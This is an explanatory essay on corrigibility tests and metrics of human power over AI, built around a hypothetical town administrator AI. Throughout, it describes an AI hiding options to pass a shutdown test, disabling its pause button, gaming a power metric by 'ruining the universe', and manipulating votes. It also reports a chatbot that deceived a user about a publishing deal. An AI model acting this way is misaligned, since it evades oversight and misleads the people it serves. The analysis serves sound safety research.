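The town's screened menu passes all of Carey and Everitt's conditions, even though it leaves out the hospital wing and the land. Suppose the administrator is obedient, so it always stops when asked. Shutting it down means nothing gets built, which is worth 10 to residents. The administrator offers parks, a car park or building nothing, and residents choose plan C, worth 52. Vigilant residents have no reason to ask it to stop, because 52 is more than 10. Stopping it would also leave them above neutral.

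Changing what residents want doesn't help. If they came to care only about health care, the park might be worth 0 to them, but so would an empty site. If they came to hate parks, they could shut the administrator down. Whatever residents value, the off switch guarantees only that they get nothing worse than shutdown. An administrator that offered only a car park, worth 30, would also pass.

Residents also don't need to know about the hospital wing to count as vigilant. Vigilance requires them to compare carrying on with stopping, not with every other option the administrator had.

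Residents could threaten to use the off switch unless the administrator offers the wing. The administrator would lose only 4 points by offering it. But residents would have to know that the wing was feasible, and they would lose 42 points by carrying out the threat. The threat also works only on an AI that prefers not to be shut down. Utility indifference is meant to remove that preference, so an AI that is safer in this respect would be harder to bargain with.

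Carey and Everitt deliberately chose a single instruction, shutdown. They think solving this case is probably key to solving the general one, because an AI that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. They also point out that we can apply the test again at each moment. These are good reasons to start with shutdown, especially if the main worry is a disaster. But being able to shut an AI down doesn't give people any say over which of many acceptable things it does.

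A broader test would force other instructions as well. For each feasible plan x, we could ask whether:

P(the town gets x | do(residents ask for x)) = 1

The screened menu fails when x is the hospital wing. This test is close to a menu-level test and has the same weakness, since someone has to list the feasible plans. The system should also refuse some plans. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must restrict harmful requests, so a tester would have to decide which refusals were legitimate.

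*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) broadens the test in another way by treating shutdown as one example of changing an AI's goal. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the AI's best actions would be the same even if it knew that attempts to change the goal would fail. An AI with such a goal has no reason to try to avoid changes to it.

Hudson's method for producing these goals lets the AI reject any change without penalty, but rewards it for accepting. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for completing a task, loses 1 for disabling its off switch, and ends up with 0 if it is stopped. It would do best by ignoring requests to stop, which gives it 10, and would disable the switch if it couldn't ignore them. Hudson would instead score each action as though the AI had rejected the request, then add a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. Doing the task and accepting requests now scores 10.1,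 ignoring them scores 10, and disabling the switch scores at most 9.1. In two experiments using small simulated worlds, AI agents learned goals of this kind and behaved as intended.

For the town, the power to change the administrator's goal could be more useful than an off switch. If residents made the administrator stop caring about its land, it would have no reason to leave the land out of the options it offers, and residents wouldn't need to know in advance which plans it had been hiding. But they would still have to suspect that its goal needed changing. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage an AI from preventing changes when doing so has no downside for it, and keeping quiet about a hospital wing may well have none. Hudson also says the method covers only the first of Carey and Everitt's conditions, obedience, and leaves vigilance and caution to whoever writes the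 original goal.

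## Measures of how much people can bring about

An off switch gives people one way to change what an AI does. To compare two administrators that both have an off switch, we would need to know what else residents could bring about under each. Several researchers have tried to reduce this to a single number, which a town could use to check whether its residents were losing control from year to year. Some researchers also want AI systems to maximise the number. That is riskier, because a system that maximises a measure will exploit whatever the measure gets wrong.

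### Empowerment

The oldest of these measures, empowerment, comes from research on robots and animals. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a goal that would be useful to almost any creature. More sugar helps a bacterium, higher status helps a chimpanzee and more money helps a person, and they thought this was because each provides more options.

Counting actions isn't enough, because two actions may have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed channel capacity, which engineers use to measure how much information a communication line can carry. They treated a creature's actions as the message sent and what it later perceives as the message received:

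empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, which is how much someone could learn about the action by observing the later state. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. "Max" means that we use whichever pattern of choosing actions makes the mutual information highest.

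Suppose residents vote between a park and a hospital wing. The administrator carries out the winning plan 90% of the time and the losing plan 10% of the time. The most informative pattern is for each plan to win half the time, so someone who hasn't heard the result of the vote starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Once they see what the town got, the uncertainty left is:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

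The residents' empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the administrator always carried out the winning plan, and 0 if the administrator ignored the vote and tossed a coin. With four plans and a reliable administrator, it would be log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

An administrator that always carried out the losing plan would also score 1 bit, because the result would still reveal the vote perfectly. Residents could then get the plan they wanted only if they knew to vote for the other one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a similar point about computer interfaces. If someone shuffles which key does what, the same amount of information still passes from the keys to the results.

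Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that a robot could maximise empowerment and leave a person with nothing they want. In their example, the person has three moves and four possible goals, and the robot can arrange things in two ways. In the first, the robot blocks all the goals but leaves the person seven working switches unrelated to them. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches are frozen but the person can attain any of the goals. There are only 13 possible sequences (four goals, each reached at one of three moves, or no goal at all), or 3.7 bits, so a robot maximising empowerment would choose the first arrangement.

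An administrator could do the same with benches by letting residents settle ten yes-or-no questions about where to put them. Their answers could produce 1,024 different parks, which is 10 bits. The open menu, which includes the hospital wing and the return of the land, gives only 2 bits.

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) rejects empowerment partly because we can't use it to work out how much people have lost. A fall of 1 bit might mean that a town can no longer choose where a bench goes, or can no longer choose a hospital.

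### Influence over the AI's policy

Alexander Turner, who proposed non-obstruction, also adapted empowerment to ask how far people can change the AI itself. He called the result policy-modification corrigibility:

max I(people's policy now; the AI's policy later)

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. If residents can give their administrator any of eight policies, the score is 3 bits. If the administrator disables the controls, or manipulates residents into always giving it the same policy, the score is 0. Honest persuasion needn't lower the score, because residents can still ignore it.

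This measure could reveal control that doesn't appear on any menu. Residents with a screened menu, for example, may still be able to change the administrator's screening rule. But the measure shares some of empowerment's faults. Residents who could change only the typeface on the ballot paper would score several bits, and an AI that adopted the opposite of whatever policy they specified could get the maximum score. Turner points out that an AI would also score highly if it killed someone just before changing its policy as that person had asked. He thinks the quantity is worth having, but definitely not safe for a capable AI to maximise.

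### The chance of attaining each goal

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, wanted a measure that counts only influence over things people might want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they proposed one based on how likely a person would be to attain each possible goal if they tried. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they revised the theory and derived more of it from axioms.

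In the revised version, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the town has a hospital wing. The person's capability, C, for a given goal is:

- 1 if the person has already attained the goal
- 0 if everything has ended without it
- γ × (the average value of C at the next step) otherwise

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so goals that take longer count for less. If γ is 0.99, a goal that someone is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. The person's power is then:

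power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum covers every possible goal, including goals nobody has. Heitzig and Potham consider this an advantage because people's goals change and an AI can't reliably infer them. If a person is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose, each capability is 1 (ignoring delay), the sum is k, and their power is log₂ k bits.

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how strongly the measure favours reliable attainment, and the axioms require it to be above 1. With ζ = 2, two goals that someone can attain for certain are worth 1 bit. Four goals, each attained half the time, are worth log₂(4 × 0.25), which is 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both sets would be worth 1 bit.

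The capabilities come from a model of how people would really behave, mistakes included, which is a clear improvement on empowerment. Suppose the ballot identifies the four plans on the open menu only by code number, so residents have to guess and have a 25% chance of getting whichever plan they want. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because each vote still leads to a different plan. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's score is log₂(4 × 0.0625), or −2 bits. A negative score means that chance determines the outcome. An outcome that is certain and that nobody can affect scores 0, since the one goal it fulfils has a capability of 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, from −log₂ k when chance decides everything to log₂ k when the person does.

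The 2025 paper also tested the idea in a small simulated world, where a locked door blocked a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and its only objective was to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, though in a world with one locked door, a robot has few ways to raise the power score that people would dislike.

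Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues proved that when goals don't overlap, a high enough score of this kind guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about which goals people can attain. They compared the two measures in 1,000 random environments with no useless switches or scrambled controls. The average rank correlation was 0.58 (1 would mean that both measures always ranked situations in the same order), so the choice of measure matters even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

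### One park or four

Someone still has to draw up the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham require "coverage", which means that every possible state must belong to at least one goal. A designer therefore can't leave out the hospital wing, but can still put it in the same goal as the parks, such as "the town builds something".

The list's grain, or how finely it divides outcomes, can determine the verdict. Here are the scores for the town's menus with three lists, each covering every plan. The scores assume that residents always get the plan they vote for, and they ignore delay.

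| Menu | Each plan is a goal | The four parks are one goal | Two goals: plans that cost the AI something, and plans that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (A, B, C, D) | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Screened (A, C, E, H) | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Open (C, F, G, H) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

In the first column, the score counts options, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms required. Heitzig and Potham have a similar axiom, neutrality, under which the score depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Being able to poison the reservoir would therefore add as much to the score as being able to build a hospital wing. In the second column, the narrow menu's score drops to 0 because residents get a park however they vote. Only the third column gives the screened menu a score of 0, and to draw up that list we would have to know what the administrator objects to.

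Klyubin and colleagues noticed the problem of grain in 2005. Turning a page with the left hand instead of the right reveals the same page, but the reader sees and feels a different hand move, so it is unclear whether this counts as a different result. They decided to count whatever differences the agent perceives. That rule suits a robot choosing its sensors, but residents can easily see which trees they got, so it would give the narrow menu its full 2 bits.

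Overlapping goals cause another problem. Suppose the list treats the four parks as one goal and also includes the goal that the sun rises tomorrow. Residents with the narrow menu are certain to attain both, so their score rises from 0 to 1 bit although they control neither. The 2025 paper suggests a list in which every outcome belongs to exactly one goal, which would prevent this, but the revised axioms don't require such a list.

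Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score if it divides some goals into many more variations than others, whether by honest mistake or through manipulation. As an alternative, they consider treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a separate goal. Nobody would then need to write a list, but someone would still have to decide how detailed the model should be. If it recorded every bench, every arrangement of benches would be a goal. Their earlier paper advised against treating single states as goals for roughly this reason, since the score would change whenever someone refined the model.

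Another option is to stop adding goals together. In Oberman's theory, a person has at least as much power in one situation as in another if they can guarantee at least as good a result under every possible way of valuing outcomes. A menu of all eight plans therefore ranks above any shorter one, whichever goals are listed. But the narrow and open menus can't be ranked, because someone might care only about the trees in plan D. The guarantee must hold whatever the AI might say, so the measure counts the AI's power to mislead people even if the AI never uses that power. Oberman compares this with Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination.

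### How many options to offer

An obvious way to stop an administrator from hiding plans is to make it offer everything feasible. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives a reason not to do this when the list is long, because people make mistakes. In their model, the chance that someone picks the option they want from a menu of k is:

e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1)

The parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the person chooses. At 0 they guess, and at high values they almost always get it right. Each extra option adds a goal they could attain, but also makes all the others harder to pick out. Their power is highest when:

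k ≈ (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options:

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits |

An AI that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could, because empowerment takes no account of people's mistakes.

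The town's administrator can't use this result to defend its four-plan menus, because only eight plans are feasible and, with these figures, residents would have more power if it offered all eight. If there were a thousand feasible plans, the administrator would have a good reason to leave most of them out.

The figure of 19 depends heavily on both parameters, though. With β = 2 the best menu has about six options, and with β = 4 it has about 54. An administrator that described residents as easily confused could therefore justify a much shorter menu. Nineteen options is also an odd ideal if residents pick the wrong one nearly half the time. With ζ = 3 instead of 2, the best menu has about ten options and residents pick the right one 69% of the time.

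When a ballot has a long list of feasible plans, grouping them could help more than removing some. Suppose there are 64 plans and β is 3. From a single list, residents would pick the right plan 24% of the time, for a score of 1.90 bits. Now suppose they first choose among eight groups and then among the eight plans in that group, and are as reliable at each step as with any list of eight. They would pick the right plan 55% of the time, for a score of 4.27 bits.

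The formula also doesn't determine which 19 plans to offer. If each plan counts as its own goal, 19 versions of the park score as high as 19 plans with different purposes.

### Convenient goals and models

All these choices become more dangerous if made by the AI that benefits from them. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham warned that faults in training could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, and so to wishful thinking. In their 2026 revision, they extend the warning to goal sets and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

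Suppose the town's administrator lists twelve versions of the park as separate goals and the hospital wing as one goal. If residents can attain all thirteen, they score 3.70 bits. If the administrator then stops offering the wing, their score falls only to 3.58, so the loss looks trivial. If the list had one goal for all versions of the park and one for the wing, the score would have fallen from 1 bit to 0.

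The administrator's model of the world would hide the loss altogether if it conveniently but wrongly ruled out building the wing. The wing's capability would then be 0, and under one of the axioms, adding an unattainable goal to the list leaves a person's power unchanged. Leaving the wing off the menu therefore wouldn't lower the residents' score, which would be the same as in a town that really couldn't build one.

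Even with an honest list and an accurate model, an AI that maximised this score might resist some kinds of control. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It would usually disable only the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive people of its help. In an example where people have 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, the AI also disables the pause button if the chance that people would press it at any step is more than about 1 in 11. An administrator like this would fail Carey and Everitt's test of obedience while trying to keep residents powerful. Heitzig and Potham add that such an AI might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them attain more goals.

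These results are a reason to use such scores for monitoring but not in an AI's objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same distinction for a related statistic of their own, calculable from records of how often people achieved the goals they pursued. They argue that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

### Acting on one's own values

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, took another approach. He asked how much better things turn out for people when their actions follow from their own values than when their actions follow from values drawn at random. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, proposed building AI models whose only aim is to let the person in charge guide and correct them. One of the training methods they suggested would reward models according to a formal measure of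 this, and they cited Harms's earlier work on how to design one. His measure of power was central to that work:

power = average of v(d) − average of v(d′)

To calculate it, we draw two sets of values, v and v′, from a fixed distribution. The outcome d is what happens if the person acts on v, and d′ is what happens if they act on v′. In both cases, we suppose the person's real values are v′, which matters if an AI can read someone's values before they act. We judge both outcomes by v.

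In Harms's example, servants bring food to a queen, Alice. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%.

| What the servants do | Average value when Alice's order follows her own values | Average value when it follows random values | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31 |
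| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 57 |
| Read her body language and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The servants in the last row would always bring Alice her favourite food in real life. They score 0 because her orders make no difference.

In a discussion of the measure, a reader asked why an AI wouldn't manipulate the orders, for example by persuading Alice always to ask for pizza if that were the easiest thing to provide. Harms replied that her power would then be 0. She would order pizza whatever her values were, so the two averages would be the same, even though she loves pizza. By the same reasoning, an administrator would gain nothing from a campaign that got every resident to vote for a park regardless of what they cared about, though the simple test would not detect this manipulation.

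The distribution of values, like Heitzig and Potham's list of goals, can distinguish between options more or less finely. Suppose each plan's value is an independent random number between 0 and 100, and residents always vote for their favourite. The best of four plans is worth 80 on average, and a plan chosen by someone with unrelated values is worth 50, so every four-plan menu scores the difference, 30. If the distribution instead always gives the four parks the same value, the narrow menu of four parks scores 0. Harms wanted to fix the distribution in advance and give simpler values more weight. If the distribution followed people's actual values, an AI could raise the score by making those values more random.

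### How ruining everything raises the score

Harms later found a serious flaw in the measure and described it under the heading "Oops I Ruined the Universe". The score is the difference between two averages, so an AI can raise it by making the second average worse.

Suppose an AI can produce any outcome, and can tell both what a person values and which values their action expresses. When the two differ, the AI acts on the expressed values. When they match, it makes the world as bad as possible according to as many different values as it can.

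In the first average, the action expresses v while the person's real values are v′. These are separate random draws, so they almost never match, and the AI obeys and produces an outcome that is good according to v. In the second average, the action expresses v′, which always matches the person's real values, so the AI ruins everything and the outcome is terrible according to v too. The second average is therefore a large negative number, and subtracting it increases the score.

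With invented figures, suppose that an outcome someone asked for is worth 100 to them, one that someone else asked for is worth 50, and a ruined world is worth −100 to everybody:

| What the AI does | First average | Second average | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Obeys only when actions and values don't match, and otherwise ruins everything | 100 | −100 | 200 |

If the two draws are identical, the two terms cancel and the AI loses nothing by ruining that world as well. The obedience in the first average is almost entirely hypothetical. Real people's actions usually express their values, so these people would live in the ruined world. The AI would still score four times as high as an obedient one.

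Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power doesn't have this flaw, because it adds up chances of success and subtracts nothing. The flaw is closer to that of a menu's spread, which an administrator can increase by adding a terrible option. A tester using Harms's measure could guard against the flaw by reporting the two averages separately, since the −100 would then be obvious.

Harms considered removing the second average. The AI would then have a reason to let people express their wishes clearly, but if someone's instructions were ambiguous, it might pursue whatever most possible values have in common, such as gaining power for itself. He also tried adding another layer of random values, which made the formula more complicated and kept the minus sign. He eventually abandoned the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. He still thinks corrigibility is a promising aim, but advises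 people not to trust his mathematics. Few people had checked it closely, and none of the researchers who read it seemed to have noticed the problem.

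## Evidence from systems that limit what people can choose

The town and its administrator are invented, but several groups of researchers have tested real software that limits people's choices. In most of their experiments, leaving an option out did not serve any goal of the software. The results are therefore better evidence of how short menus affect people than of why an AI might write one.

### Choosing from a computed list

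People who get advice from a computer have to decide when to trust it, and they often judge badly. The software can instead offer a short list of possible answers and make the person choose from it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven or bicycle. The participants made 194,407 choices about 1,200 photographs.

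An image classifier scored every category, and those that scored above a threshold went on a list. People had to choose from this list in the strict version, but in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and give a different answer.

People were right 76.0% of the time without a list, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. At every threshold worth considering, people did better with the strict version than with the lenient one. In the lenient version, people sometimes found the right answer when it was missing from the list, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it.

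Accuracy is a poor guide to control, so this result would not give an administrator a good reason to stop residents from writing their own plans on the ballot. If the list held only the classifier's top answer, people would be right 84.8% of the time but would have no choice at all. Each photograph also had a right answer that didn't depend on who was looking at it, which isn't true of a town's budget.

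### Errors people would not have made alone

A list that raises average accuracy can still make some people choose wrongly when they would have been right without the list. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) called this counterfactual harm and estimated how often it happens. They took 32,431 choices that 145 people had made without a list and worked out which correct answers a list would have ruled out.

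The same person cannot answer a question for the first time both with and without a list, so the estimate needs an assumption. The stronger of the two assumptions considered is that anyone who would find the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that contained it. Under this assumption, a list does harm only when it omits the right answer and the person would otherwise have chosen it.

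The weaker assumption is that shortening a list without removing the right answer doesn't lower people's average accuracy. Experiments can check this, and it held except when the photographs were very easy. But it gives only a range for the harm. Suppose 100 choices divide up like this:

| | Right answer on the list | Right answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| Person would be right alone | 73 | 3 |
| Person would be wrong alone | 22 | 2 |

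The list certainly causes 3 errors. It might also correct the 22 errors in the first column while causing 22 new ones among the 73, which would leave the average unchanged. The harm could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 25%. The researchers often found a wide range in their data too.

Under the stronger assumption, the researchers used a tenth of the photographs to find thresholds that should keep harm below 1% or 5%, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits. The method usually kept harm below the limit, but every threshold that shortened the lists caused some harm. On the most distorted photographs they used, the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit. On clearer photographs, there was little conflict between improving accuracy and limiting harm.

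The town could use this method before publishing a menu. It could let a random sample of residents choose from all the feasible plans, and count how often their choice was missing from the menu. Everyone who chose the return of the land would find it missing from the screened menu. The town would still need a full list of feasible plans.

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out a further difficulty, which is that ranking several options by the harm they do can go round in a circle. For example, suppose the town could build a library, a pool or a theatre, and three equal groups of residents rank them differently:

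| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Library | Pool | Theatre |
| Group 2 | Pool | Theatre | Library |
| Group 3 | Theatre | Library | Pool |

Replacing the library with the pool would leave two-thirds of residents worse off, as would replacing the pool with the theatre or the theatre with the library. This cycle doesn't arise in the photograph experiments, because an answer is either right or wrong, but it might arise when a town chooses between several plans.

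### Whose scores make the list

The same research group later tried short lists on people who had to make a series of decisions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game in which a fire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile. An AI scores the burning tiles from 0 to 1, and the player may choose any tile that satisfies:

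score ≥ best score − ε

The system also adds a small random boost to every score except the best. Players can choose any burning tile when ε is 1, but little besides the tile the AI scores highest when ε is 0.

The best setting for ε was around 0.1. Players with that setting did 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI by itself, so the players added something, although most of their improvement came from the AI. The researchers call ε the level of human agency and set it to whatever produces the best results. They acknowledge that a toy wildfire game may not tell us much about real decisions.

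In the game, the AI and the player both wanted to save the forest, so it didn't matter whose scores made the list. For the town it would matter a great deal. Suppose we apply the rule to the town's eight plans, with ε at 0.2 and no random boost:

| What the scores measure | Plans on the menu |
|---|---|
| Value to residents | F and G (the hospital wing and the return of the land) |
| How little the plan costs the AI | A, B, C, D, E and H (everything else) |

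The two menus share no plans, and the one that reflects the AI's interests is three times as long. Evidence that narrowing a menu helps people therefore applies only to menus narrowed using people's own goals.

### Lists that people can ignore

A list can change people's decisions even when they are free to ignore it. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, studied a system in which the person proposes a list of possible answers first and the AI responds with its own. The basic version makes two promises:

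P(right answer missing from the AI's list, given that the person had it) ≤ ε

P(right answer on the AI's list, given that the person missed it) ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses the error rates ε and δ. The first promise protects what people already know, and the second gives them a reason to consult the AI.

In an experiment with 50 people, each participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. The AI replied with a list. The participant then looked again for half a second and revised the guess, and the AI replied once more before the participant gave a final answer. Each participant did this 20 times.

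In one version of the system, people who began with the right number in their range gave it up 5.1% of the time if the AI's lists included it, but 35.3% of the time if a list left it out. In another version, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time if the AI included it, but 6.4% of the time if it didn't.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect, because the AI may have left out the right number mostly on hard pictures, where people would have wavered anyway. But the researchers also randomly assigned people to versions with different target rates for leaving out the right number. People gave up more right answers when the target was 30% than when it was 5%, which is better evidence that the omissions themselves changed people's minds.

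Under the simple test, these people controlled their answers, since they could have kept their own numbers. Yet leaving a number off a list they were free to ignore made them less likely to choose it. An administrator might similarly get the result it wanted by publishing a list of "recommended" plans while leaving the ballot open to other plans.

Having people propose their own options first could help residents, but the system keeps its promises only because it eventually learns the right answers. After each problem, it updates a threshold that determines how long its lists are:

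new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − ε)

"Error" is 1 if the AI broke the promise and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, one error raises the threshold as much as 19 successes lower it, so the error rate settles near 5%. A town never learns in this way which budget was right, but it could still require the administrator to include every feasible plan that residents proposed.

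### What someone could get by acting differently

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) develops an audit of what a recommendation system, such as one for films, would offer if people behaved differently. A film is reachable for a viewer if some permitted change to the viewer's ratings would make the system recommend it. The viewer's recourse is the percentage of unseen films they can reach, and availability is the percentage of films that at least one viewer can reach. This is a menu-level test in which people can change what they are offered by changing their behaviour.

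Many recommenders describe each film and each viewer with a few numbers, multiply them together and recommend the film with the highest total. With two numbers each, the score is:

film₁ × viewer₁ + film₂ × viewer₂

Suppose there are five unseen films: East (1, 0), North (0, 1), West (−1, 0), South (0, −1) and Centre (0.2, 0.2). Whatever the viewer's numbers are, one of the first four always scores at least as high as Centre. If the system recommends one film at a time, nobody can get it to recommend Centre, so four of the five films are available and availability is 80%. Dean and colleagues prove that, in general, the available films are those at the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the films.

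What a particular viewer can reach also depends on which ratings they may change. Suppose a viewer is currently at (1, 0), and changing one old rating would move only the second number:

| Ratings the viewer may change | Where the viewer can move | Films within reach | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) only | East | 20% |
| One, within a narrow range | (1, −0.5) to (1, 0.5) | East | 20% |
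| One, without limit | (1, anything) | East, North, South | 60% |
| Two that move different numbers, without limit | Anywhere | All except Centre | 80% |

The films and the recommender are the same in every row, but the viewer's recourse ranges from 20% to 80%. An auditor who assumed that viewers could rewrite their whole history would rate the system much higher than one who assumed they could only react to new recommendations.

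A film can also be reachable in theory but almost impossible to reach in practice if, for example, the viewer would have to give bad ratings to dozens of films they love. Dean and colleagues therefore include a measure of how difficult each change is for the viewer. An earlier study, *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems* (2015), simulated people browsing from one recommendation to the next. With realistic limits on their browsing, the simulated users couldn't navigate any of the networks tested, though more diverse recommendations helped.

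### People whom no permitted change would help

The same kind of audit matters more when the decision is about a loan. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, check whether a person could get a different decision through any change that is actually possible for them. They call this recourse verification. In their example, a lender predicts whether 150 people will repay a loan, and knows only whether they have applied before and whether they are at least 60:

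| Applicant | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application, under 60 | 10 | 25 | Approve |
| First application, 60 or over | 11 | 25 | Approve |
| Applied before, under 60 | 12 | 25 | Approve |
| Applied before, 60 or over | 27 | 15 | Refuse |

The 42 people in the last row can't get younger or undo an earlier application, so nothing they do will get them a loan, even though 15 of them would have repaid it. The lender may never have meant to exclude anyone, since this is the most accurate way to use the two facts.

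If the lender deleted records of old applications after a year, all 42 people without recourse could wait and then count as first-time applicants, whom the model approves. The number without recourse would fall to 0 without any change to the model.

Kothari and colleagues describe two kinds of mistakes in audits. A loophole is a suggested change that isn't possible, such as getting younger. A blindspot is a possible change that the audit leaves out. Changes can also have side effects. Someone who waits two years to build a longer account history also ages two years, which in this example could move a 58-year-old from the third row to the fourth.

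To avoid both mistakes, Kothari and colleagues use a method that lists everything a person could reach and reports no recourse only after checking the whole list. If the list is incomplete and nothing on it would be approved, the method gives no verdict. They recommend using such audits to find harmful models, not to certify safe ones, because a general list of possible changes ignores individual circumstances. When even a generous list contains no way to get a loan, there almost certainly isn't one, but a particular applicant may be unable to use a way that is listed.

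A town should be just as careful when it audits its administrator. Suppose the hospital wing could get onto the menu only if every resident signed a petition on the same day. An audit might report that the wing was reachable, but that would show very little about the residents' control.

### Feeling in control

People can still feel in control after they have lost control, so asking residents whether they feel in control is easier but unreliable. According to research reviewed in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, outside influences can also manipulate that feeling.

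Experiments can vary how much control people have and separately measure how much they feel they have. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people gave a computer commands. With specific commands, they chose left or right and could move towards a reward. With general commands, they couldn't choose the direction and won or lost points at random. After each trial they estimated a time interval, a measure psychologists use because people often perceive less time between an action and its result when they feel responsible for the result. After 18 trials, they also rated their sense of agency on a five-point scale.

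This design can test whether people feel more in control when they have more real influence. To test whether long menus create a false sense of control, an experiment would also have to vary the number of options separately from their outcomes. One group could choose among ten nearly identical parks, while another chose between a park and a hospital wing. If the first group felt more in control, a town that relied on surveys would have reason to doubt its results.

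### Recommendations that change what people want

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* also simulates people who get recommendations from an AI that is truthful, doesn't coerce them and tries to do what they intend. Even so, random differences in experience can grow into lasting biases. The simulations use temporal-difference learning, in which an agent updates its estimate of an option's value as it gains experience. In the simplest case, the update is:

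new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

An even simpler example shows how luck might remove an option. Suppose two restaurants are equally good, and each serves a good meal (worth 1) half the time and a bad one (worth 0) otherwise. An AI starts with an estimate of 0 for both, with α at 0.5, and tries each once. If the first meal is good and the second is bad, the estimates become 0.5 and 0. If the AI then always recommends the restaurant with the higher estimate, it will never recommend the second one again, because bad meals at the first lower its estimate but never to 0.

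Options can therefore disappear without any motive, although people lose them either way.

In other simulations, the AI could also influence what the simulated people valued. It changed their goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people are learning algorithms, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real people, who may be harder or easier to sway. But the result suggests that small influences can add up when they all push in the same direction. The proposed remedy is a fixed limit on how much an AI can influence values.

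### Choice among many options

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people can lack a meaningful choice even when they have plenty of options. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, irreversible decisions that people knowingly make their own, aware of the life they are giving up. People can also drift into a new life without really deciding to, or convert to one under pressure. Ji thinks AI systems can make drifting or converting look like opting by presenting one future as the realistic or responsible choice.

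In Ji's first example, a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry spent months talking to a chatbot that praised his work. It told him it was negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He later took more than 500 pages of chat records to the company's office to demand an explanation. In the second, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to.

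The guard's case is fairly easy for a test of control to handle, because the option was false and an accurate description would have exposed it. The student's case is harder, since nobody lied and other degrees were available. Ji also observes that audits of recourse usually begin after someone has set the goal, such as getting a loan, and don't cover how people came to want it.

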